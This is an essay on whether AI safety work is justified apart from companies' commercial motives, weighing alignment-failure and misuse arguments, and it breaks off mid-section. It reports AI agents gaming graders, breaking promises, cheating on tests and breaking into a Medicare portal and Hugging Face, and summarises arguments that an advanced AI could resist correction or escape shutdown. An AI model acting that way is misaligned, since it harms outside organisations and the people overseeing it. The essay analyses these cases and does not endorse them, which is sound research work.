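# Arguments for AI safety work that do not rest on competitive advantage, and whether advocates' motives matter

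## The dispute over why people work on AI safety

AI safety work is research, testing, engineering and policy meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Many of the people who do it work for the companies that build those systems, and critics have long suspected that the companies have business reasons for it. That suspicion became a public dispute in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for slower progress in the most capable models. Within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for limits again on 30 November. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan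 obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry steers public rules to serve its own interest instead of the public's. Sacks argued that large companies can afford such rules but startups can't, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. There was criticism from the left too. In June, The New Republic had described Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as wealthy men with a financial interest in rules that protect their business.

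### What the work is and who pays for it

An AI model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data. Its developers do not write that behaviour line by line, so they cannot tell what it will do just by reading its code. Much safety work addresses this problem. Researchers look for training methods that make a model do what its developers and users intend, and for ways to see what happens inside it. Testers give a model tasks before release, for instance to find out whether it will help with a cyberattack. Engineers build safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Policy specialists draft standards, reporting rules and laws.

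Amodei's reasoning for this, given in the November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, what safeguards they add and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Some of the work is far from any product. *Math for AI safety* (2026), for example, invites mathematicians to prove theorems about open problems in the field.

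Companies, universities, nonprofits and governments all work on AI safety. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which analyses the research literature, drew on papers from Anthropic, Google and Meta, from university centres such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, from nonprofits such as METR (which tests AI models) and Redwood Research, and from a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are also *frontier companies*, meaning they build the most capable AI models. The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which gives one person's estimates, put it at about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from 400 three years earlier. Of the 1,100, 600 did technical work.

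Frontier companies pay their own safety staff, while most nonprofits rely on philanthropy. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Other groups draw on more varied types of funding. Epoch AI, which studies where AI is heading, gets most of its money from grants and donations but also has funding or contracts from AI companies, including Google, and from government agencies.

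Company money and charitable money are hard to separate, and at least one funder worries about the overlap. According to Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, Coefficient Giving donates some of its equity to the Against Malaria Foundation to avoid holding a stake in companies whose regulation its own grants may influence.

Recent commitments to make society more resilient to AI look modest beside what the industry spends on building it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists commitments ranging from $25 billion pledged by the OpenAI Foundation, for causes that include technical work on resilience, to seed grants of at most £200,000 each from the UK AI Security Institute. The infrastructure programme Stargate alone involves pledges of $500 billion over four years.

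Money can also influence which subjects researchers choose, even when everyone involved is sincere. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), corporate researchers favour work done before release, such as alignment and testing, and pay less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. If that is right, critics can fairly complain about what companies leave out, but the quality of the work companies do publish is a separate question.

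### Competitive and non-competitive reasons

A *competitive reason* for safety work is one that depends on a company gaining an advantage over its rivals or from regulation. The advantage can be reputation, which helps a company recruit, or sales, since a bank or hospital may prefer the supplier with the better safety record. It can also come from a cost or rule that hinders newcomers more than established companies. For example, a compulsory $2 million audit would take half the revenue of a startup with $4 million in revenue, but only 0.02% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion. A company may also hope to win lighter rules by pointing to its voluntary testing as proof that it doesn't need to be compelled.

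A company's support for regulation can look like an attempt to keep out competitors, and its opposition can look like an attempt to avoid constraints. Almost any position on AI policy can therefore be explained by self-interest, so a critic who wants to show that this explanation is correct needs more evidence than the position itself.

A rule for *open-weight models* could burden small developers and also catch dangerous models. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Sacks objected that Amodei's plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use, because only big laboratories can absorb its fixed costs. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates usually reply that small models carry risks of their own, especially when people can download them and customise them until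 few guardrails remain.

A *non-competitive reason* for safety work does not depend on any company gaining an advantage. A rough test is whether the reason would remain if a government nationalised every AI company and ran them all at cost. Competitive reasons would disappear, because nobody would have market share to defend. But if an AI system could still help somebody build a biological weapon, there would still be a reason to test for that.

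In 2024, the research group AI Impacts set out ten arguments that AI could threaten humanity's existence, each as a short list of premises with counterarguments. None of the premises is about who would profit. One argument is roughly that people usually understand the mechanisms of what they build but not those inside current AI systems, that poorly understood systems are more likely to do unwanted things, and that the damage could be very large if such systems are powerful. Someone can dispute this without knowing who proposed it, and AI Impacts itself offers the counterargument that people have long used biological products without fully understanding them.

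The argument from expert opinion relies on the judgement of groups of AI researchers and forecasters, whose median estimates of the chance of human extinction or something similar are often between 0.4% and 5%. AI Impacts raises the worry that most of these groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting. The argument does not depend on anyone making money, though the experts must be worth listening to.

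In practice, there are often both kinds of reason for the same act, such as testing a model before release. According to the Economic Security Project, an American advocacy group, a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary arrangement in which developers of the most powerful models give the US government up to 30 days of access before release. If a company takes part, testers might find that its model gives real help to someone planning an attack, and it is better to learn this before millions of people have the model. That reason for testing would hold in the nationalised industry too.

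The company may also have commercial reasons. Customers may like that a government has examined the product. A short delay may also cost less than a forced shutdown. That month, the Commerce Department had used contested legal authority to make Anthropic take down its two most capable models three days after launch, and the models stayed offline for 18 days. A company may also find a voluntary scheme less burdensome than a licence. These motives don't change what a competent test would find. A company that cared only about appearances might choose an easy test, but outsiders could criticise that choice.

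Amodei deliberately combines the two kinds of reason. Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", is to make responsible practices a competitive advantage so that other companies copy them. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. On this account, the competitive reason helps spread practices that are worth adopting anyway. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

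The technology critic Dave Karpf draws a less flattering conclusion about the same company in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but expects it to give way whenever it obstructs Anthropic's business. Both accounts describe mixed motives, but they differ on which motive prevails when the two conflict. A single act that serves both motives cannot show which account is right.

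### Three questions in one dispute

When people argue about why the companies are calling for caution, they tend to run three questions together:

1. Is the danger real?
2. Is a given rule or project a good response to it?
3. Does a given body deserve the public's trust to carry it out?

Whether a risk is real, whether a proposed remedy would work, and who should run it are separate questions. A biologist might be sure that AI could help a terrorist make a pathogen but think a proposed audit would do nothing to prevent it. A legislator might support the audit but want a government agency to run it instead of a nonprofit with friends in the industry.

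The critics of autumn 2026 differ a good deal when their answers are separated this way. Karpf accepts that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and calls Amodei's proposals "potentially good ideas" whose details matter. Karpf objects mainly to the third point, not wanting the industry to design its own supervision. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, similarly calls it foolish to say that no regulation is needed and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The New Republic's June article presents the danger as less extreme. It dismisses talk of a new god, predicts scams, automated warfare and children who never learn to read or think for themselves, and calls for stringent regulation on those grounds.

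Sacks raises three objections. In an interview with CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown and said "I think this is becoming a panic." His second objection, about fixed costs, concerns the rule. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator that Amodei proposed as a monitor. Each claim needs its own evidence, because proof that METR is too close to Anthropic would not show what an audit costs a startup.

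Loose wording makes the questions harder to separate. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) advises readers to treat the chief executives' apocalyptic talk as "a misdirection play". Barrett is criticizing what that talk does to public debate and does not rule out real danger, though a hasty reader could take the phrase to mean that there is nothing to fear. Barrett calls the public's grim mood understandable and mentions that in July autonomous AI agents created by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems.

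A speaker's motives may matter to all three questions, though perhaps to different degrees and in different ways. Someone who says "they only want to keep out rivals" should at least say which question the remark is meant to answer.

### Motives and justifications

The critics are right that people on all sides of this dispute have interests at stake. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues from the right that a little scepticism about motive is only fair when someone with so much money at stake in AI asks for aggressive regulation. The same scepticism would have to extend to opponents of a slowdown. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pushed back against slowing down, as ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported. Critics told Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, that a slowdown could entrench the leading laboratories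 just as many others were trying to catch up. If so, the companies that are catching up have a commercial reason to object.

Employees also don't all want what their chief executive wants. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The signatories from Meta were almost certainly not speaking for Zuckerberg, although all the signatories depend on their companies for pay, so they are not disinterested either.

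A *motive* is what moves someone to advocate something, while a *justification* is a reason in favour of the thing itself. The two can coincide but often don't. Suppose a seat belt manufacturer lobbies for a law requiring a belt in every car seat. Its motive is to sell millions more belts. The justification for the law is that belts hold people in place in a crash and so prevent deaths and injuries. Anyone can check this with crash tests and accident records, and the results don't depend on whether the manufacturer profits. A good motive does not supply a justification either. A parent who has lost a child in a crash may sincerely campaign for a device that does not work.

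Now suppose that the manufacturer's draft law requires one particular buckle, which the manufacturer has patented. A legislator could accept everything in the accident records and still ask whether another buckle would work as well. Suppose the manufacturer also offers to run the laboratory that certifies every belt, including its competitors' belts. The crash tests would not show whether the legislator should accept that offer.

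## The argument from alignment failure

Seat belts have crash tests. The nearest equivalent for AI is evidence about how the systems behave, and one of the main non-competitive arguments for safety work draws on it. The argument concerns *alignment failure*, which means an AI system pursuing something other than what its developers or users intended. As numbered premises, it goes like this:

1. Developers are building capable AI systems that act on their own.
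2. Training does not reliably give those systems the goals their developers intend.
3. Some of the resulting failures can escape testing.
4. Some failures would be severe or irreversible.
5. Work done now lowers the chance of them.

The conclusion is that the work is justified. No premise mentions who gains, so the argument would survive the nationalisation of every AI company.

The argument doesn't require disaster to be likely. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a failure that would cost $1 trillion, and a research programme would cut that chance to 0.9%. On average the programme would save $1 billion, so it would be well worth $100 million. These figures are made up, and nobody has reliable real ones, so critics can challenge the argument on that point. Even if the argument justifies spending $100 million on testing, it doesn't necessarily justify stopping AI development, which would cost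 far more.

### Warnings from before the industry

In 1951, when nobody was selling artificial intelligence, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in a Manchester lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities once they existed. He argued that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. In a BBC radio talk the same year, he considered keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, and called the danger remote but near enough to cause anxiety. He said little in either talk about why a machine's aims would differ from its makers'.

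Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, took up that problem in the journal *Science* in 1960. He warned that if a machine acts too fast for people to step in, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. He compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, who gets a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he can't make it stop. Wiener also pointed to a program that had learned to beat its creator, Arthur Samuel of IBM, at checkers. Samuel published a rebuttal in the same journal that year, arguing that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people haven't put in.

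Samuel's reply is weaker for today's models, whose behaviour developers don't write line by line. It is still partly right, since developers choose what the training rewards, but what they reward can differ from what they want.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) credits Good with introducing this idea of an intelligence explosion. Good opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. He called it the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to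 tell them how to control it.

These dates rule out the theory that today's companies invented the fear as marketing, though companies can still use it commercially. The dates don't show that the fear is justified. Turing, Wiener and Good were reasoning mostly about machines that did not yet exist, but researchers can now examine how training goes wrong in real ones.

### How training can teach a model to please its grader

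In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks and a *grader*, usually an automated program, scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Suppose developers want a model that writes working software. They can't measure directly whether software works, so they write tests, and the grader gives high scores to code that passes.

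Most passing attempts may pass because the code is right, but a few may pass because the model edited the test file or wrote code that returns only the answers the tests check for. Training relies only on the score, so it strengthens both behaviors. A trick that works on one task often fails on the next, but across thousands of tasks, the general strategy of working out what the grader checks and supplying it works almost everywhere.

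When the tests are good, this strategy and a real effort to do the job produce the same code. Developers who look only at the scores can't tell which one the model has learned. The difference appears when the tests are poor or the grader is absent.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The team was from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, they had to change that belief and see whether the behaviour changed too. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not work, because a capable model may recognise a test and respond with whatever it thinks the testers want.

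So they trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The documents described only what each party liked and never showed a model acting on it. Both copies then did the same tasks, and the researchers compared how often each copy used a given style, A rather than B:

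*gap = (rate of A when the grader prefers A and leadership prefers B) − (rate of A when the grader prefers B and leadership prefers A)*

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. In other versions, the grader's rival was the community of users or a fictional European law.

To check the method, they built three models, one loyal to the grader, one to users and one to leadership. The method mostly identified the right loyalty, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

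They then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose as training went on, though the rise was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to authority in general.

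Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a task it could complete only with that tool. One set of documents taught that the grader rewards finishing the task while leadership wants honesty, and the other set taught the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
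|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the late snapshot, the odds of a broken promise were about 68 times higher under the first set of documents than under the second, compared with about twice as high in the early snapshot. The 87% was close to the late snapshot's rate before it had seen any documents, so the documents had not taught it to break promises. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

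Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests also became more sensitive to the grader. On one style feature, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the first model and from 2 to 15 in the second. The invented documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so each model seems to have learned something broader than those tricks.

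This is good evidence for the second premise, but it comes from one training run of one model family, on short programming tasks. The snapshots had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe how a released model behaves. The failure was also not catastrophic, since the model only broke a promise about a file-editing tool.

The study also bears on the third premise, that failures can escape testing. A model that does what graders reward will look honest in an honesty test as long as it predicts that the test rewards honesty. Training it further on such tests may only make it better at predicting what graders reward. Højmark and colleagues include a few hand-picked transcripts in which this seems to happen. In one, the model reasons that it should side with users because graders will reward that.

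### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, eastern Australian time, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools) was researching medical spending. It was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

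The agent had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said there was no sign at that stage that the agent had reached personal information. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), where it said that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

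The agent pursued an ordinary research task by means that OpenAI had not authorised. As far as anyone has reported, it had no plan of its own, but the break-in still counts as an alignment failure because the developers did not intend it.

The delay may be more worrying than the damage. After a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. Even a very rare failure matters across billions of runs, since one that happens once in a hundred million runs will happen about ten times in every billion.

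The breach therefore supports the first three premises. It supports the fourth much less, because the known harm was small and the agency could repair the flaw in its portal.

### How often agents cheat

A single incident can't show how common such behaviour is. The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to try to measure this, by counting how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 software environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

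Results for eight of the 20 models appear below. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the others from Gray Swan's own page.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
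| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Earlier British tests found less variation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated 12.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 9.1% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. CyberScoop adds that cheating was unrelated to a model's capability and that the researchers blame training techniques.

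If they are right, developers can do something about it, as the fifth premise requires. The spread in Gray Swan's results also suggests that cheating is not a fixed feature of advanced AI. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With the sternest instructions, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four the instructions sometimes made cheating more common. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test equipment. So even simple measures can help a good deal, but someone has to check what the model does instead.

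These percentages describe behaviour in scenarios that testers designed, not the probability of catastrophe, and everyday rates could be higher or lower. A low score does not prove that a model is aligned, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which prevents models from learning the answers in training but may not stop them from detecting that they are being tested.

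### From small failures to severe ones

The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, suggests that minor cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. This inference needs some support. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. It also explains the July hack, in which OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents were still only trying to do well in a test, but they harmed another company.

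The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against what their users intended. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and some form of deception. The catalogue can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many runs were uneventful, but it shows that the two kinds of misbehaviour often occur together.

Severe harm doesn't require a superintelligence. An agent that can break into a statistics portal might use similar means to break into a hospital's systems, where it could permanently delete records that have no backup. The argument that AI could cause human extinction needs further steps, which Swoboda and colleagues lay out. An AI system with almost any goal has reason to keep running, acquire resources and protect its goal from change, because each of these helps it achieve that goal. It may therefore resist correction if its goal turns out to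 be wrong. If it has also become far more intelligent than people, perhaps through Good's intelligence explosion, people may not be able to overcome its resistance.

The evidence is weaker for larger harms. There are records of agents deleting files and breaking into servers, but the argument that AI could cause extinction rests on a chain of reasoning about systems that nobody has built. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR judged catastrophic risk to be low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, which is reassuring only as long as they stay limited.

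### Human frailty and checkpoints

Some critics accept that AI could do great harm but say the real problem is people. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as the Argument from Human Frailty. On this view, AI threatens humanity's existence only in combination with human weaknesses such as carelessness, greed or belief in hype. Reducing those weaknesses would therefore reduce the danger, and there are good reasons to reduce them anyway. These critics conclude that we needn't spend much on studying takeover by superintelligent machines.

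The Medicare breach gives this argument some support, because better habits would have helped at each stage. OpenAI ran an agent without the usual safeguards and then took months to tell the agency. It emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff took almost 36 hours to pick up the message.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that human weakness may not be behind every disaster. Separate research groups could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combines their results. A defender can call that carelessness too, but then every accident with any technology counts as human weakness, and the claim no longer helps anyone decide what to do. They also point out that people need to study extreme scenarios to learn which weaknesses matter most. This second reply seems stronger against any version of the argument, because whether it is reckless to give an agent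 internet access depends on what the agent is likely to do with it, which is a question for alignment research.

The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument rests on a more optimistic view of people. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, let it run without their help, automate the economy and perhaps give it access to weapons. They could refuse at any of these points, or switch the machine off later. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one." Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. He has since voiced concern about existential risk from AI, mainly through malicious use.

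Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing. By definition, a superintelligence would be better than people at planning and persuasion. It could hack its way to weapons, copy itself to other machines or make itself so useful to power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos. This reply works only if such a system comes to exist, and it relies heavily on the definition. A less capable system might well leave people time to switch it off.

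Swoboda and colleagues take the earliest checkpoint, deciding not to build the system, more seriously. It would work only if people could recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. But new abilities can appear unexpectedly, and commercial pressure gives companies a reason to play down the danger. As evidence, they note that no laboratory joined the six-month pause called for in 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group where Uuk works. In September 2026 the four biggest laboratories did endorse a slower pace, so agreement now looks less hopeless, though endorsing a slowdown is easier than carrying one out.

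The checkpoints argument is a weaker objection to safety work in general than it first seems, because checkpoints depend on safety work. People at a checkpoint need tests that a model can't game to tell whether to stop, and somebody has to keep the off switch working.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, challenge the argument more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. New methods may arrive quickly, but people and organisations adopt them much more slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital or an airline won't hand over important decisions to a system that hasn't been shown to work on lesser ones. On this view, a system that misreads instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would fail at small tasks long before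 anyone trusted it with large ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that safety should depend on getting a model's goals right. Engineers can limit what a system is permitted to do, monitor it and build in circuit breakers, as they do with other machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI as an important engineering problem and think that estimates of the chance of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. If they are right, calculations like the one about the trillion-dollar failure are of little use. They prefer policies that make society more resilient to many kinds of accident.

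The Medicare breach fits their account quite well. The agent got in through an ordinary security flaw, did little damage as far as is known, and prompted a government taskforce and a rapid review. Countries have often learned to manage new technologies through accidents like this one, small enough to recover from.

The breach also exposes a gap in the account, because it happened inside OpenAI during training and evaluation, before any hospital or airline could decide whether to adopt the agent. Slow adoption by customers does not protect outsiders from an agent that its developer has connected to the internet. Permission limits might have protected outsiders, which is a point in Narayanan and Kapoor's favour, but OpenAI would have had to apply those limits during training as well as after release.

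A good record on small tasks may also be weaker evidence than they suppose. The late o3 snapshot usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A customer who saw only that behaviour might trust it with more important work, including work that nobody grades. They would probably reply that the customer should keep monitoring the model and never let trust replace control. That is sound advice, but people have to develop the monitoring and find out whether models can evade it.

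Narayanan and Kapoor's position is thus compatible with much of the argument. They would put more money into controls and resilience and less into preparing for superintelligence, and they would resist drastic restrictions. The deepest disagreement is over the fourth premise. Learning from accidents works if the early ones are small.

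## The argument from misuse

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. A model that reliably does what its user wants is still dangerous if the user wants to hurt people. Reducing alignment failures doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful to criminals.

The argument from misuse starts from the fact that many of the people who want to do serious harm lack the skill, time or money. If AI supplies what they lack, more of them will succeed. Defenders can respond, for instance by repairing software or preparing vaccines, but not always in time. Safeguards on AI are therefore worth having, whoever owns the model, if they prevent more harm than they cause. They do cause some harm, because a filter that blocks questions about viruses also blocks students and vaccine researchers.

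### Marginal risk

Almost every useful tool helps criminals a little. The question is how much AI adds, which people in this debate call *marginal risk*, meaning the harm AI adds beyond what existing tools allow:

*marginal risk = expected harm with the AI system − expected harm with existing tools only*

Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some crime. 20 of them succeed using search engines and textbooks, and 25 would succeed with an AI system. The system's marginal risk is five crimes a year, not 25. If defenders use the same system to stop ten of the 25, only 15 succeed, so the marginal risk is negative and the system has made people safer.

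How much a model adds to the risk of misuse depends on which existing tools it is compared with. A developer deciding whether to release a model can compare it with the internet alone or with the models people can already get. The second comparison makes sense for that decision, because holding a model back achieves little if people can already download an equally capable one. But suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model raises the number of successful attacks by 5% over the one before. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together the ten releases raise the number of successful attacks by 63%.

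### A signature scheme and a programming language

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for checking that a message or website is authentic. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a way to weaken it. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, and finding it took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The one researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in that kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

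This is good evidence that AI can reduce the skill and time an attack requires. The sum would deter most petty criminals but is unlikely to deter a government. Anthropic gains from an impressive demonstration of its product, but it also published code that runs the attack, so others can check the result. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

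Finding the flaw caused no harm, because nobody had deployed HAWK. Public review exists to find such flaws before deployment. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) treats the finding as a sign both of AI's promise and of how hard it is to make security last.

On the same day, Anthropic published an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) warns that the two results are very different in quality. The AES result still shows a problem for defenders, who have to understand a flaw before they replace a system, while an attacker only needs something that works. The model found the attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

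The flaws in PHP were a more practical danger, because the language runs about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers noticed several bugs in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them, so the bugs stayed. In 2026 a team at Calif, with some help from AI, showed that attackers could exploit them. After the team told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, the largest web hosts quietly received fixes before the public release on 21 October.

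Many security experts expected mass break-ins. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that a day after the release, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Japanese banks had gone offline. Greig (2026) reported in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* that experts said most of the published attack code worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

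By 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, which were set up in a way that unusually favoured the attacker. But there were no reports of widespread exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. By then the security company Palo Alto Networks had retracted a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. On 28 October Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that China-linked hackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and enter a network linked to the US government. That week's retractions justify some caution about this report. Even if it is right, compromising 24 firewalls is far short of the mass attack that people feared.

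By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The banks' closure shows that a false alarm can do harm. But website owners patched their servers because of the alarm, so the lack of mass attacks is weak evidence that it was unnecessary. SC Media UK reported that the security firm Trail of Bits also had an unreleased exploit, which its chief executive said worked on ordinary servers.

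Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that the maintainers had known of the bug for two years. AI helped turn this apparently harmless defect into a usable attack, so it added some marginal risk. The same work also gave defenders months to prepare. Others may also have been working on it, since Amazon saw attempts to exploit the bug from 17 October, four days before the public fix. Whittaker concludes that "we got lucky", because the flaws were hard to exploit and the secret largely held. That seems fair, and it would be unwise to count on the same luck with a flaw that is easier to exploit.

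### Help for would-be biologists

A biological weapon could do far more damage than a hacked website, especially if it spread from person to person. Researchers call the help that AI gives in making such a weapon *uplift*. They usually estimate it by comparing the performance of people given AI and the internet with that of people given only the internet.

Exam scores are a poor substitute for such trials. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). That result didn't show whether a beginner could use the model's advice in a laboratory.

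*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of that question. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off.

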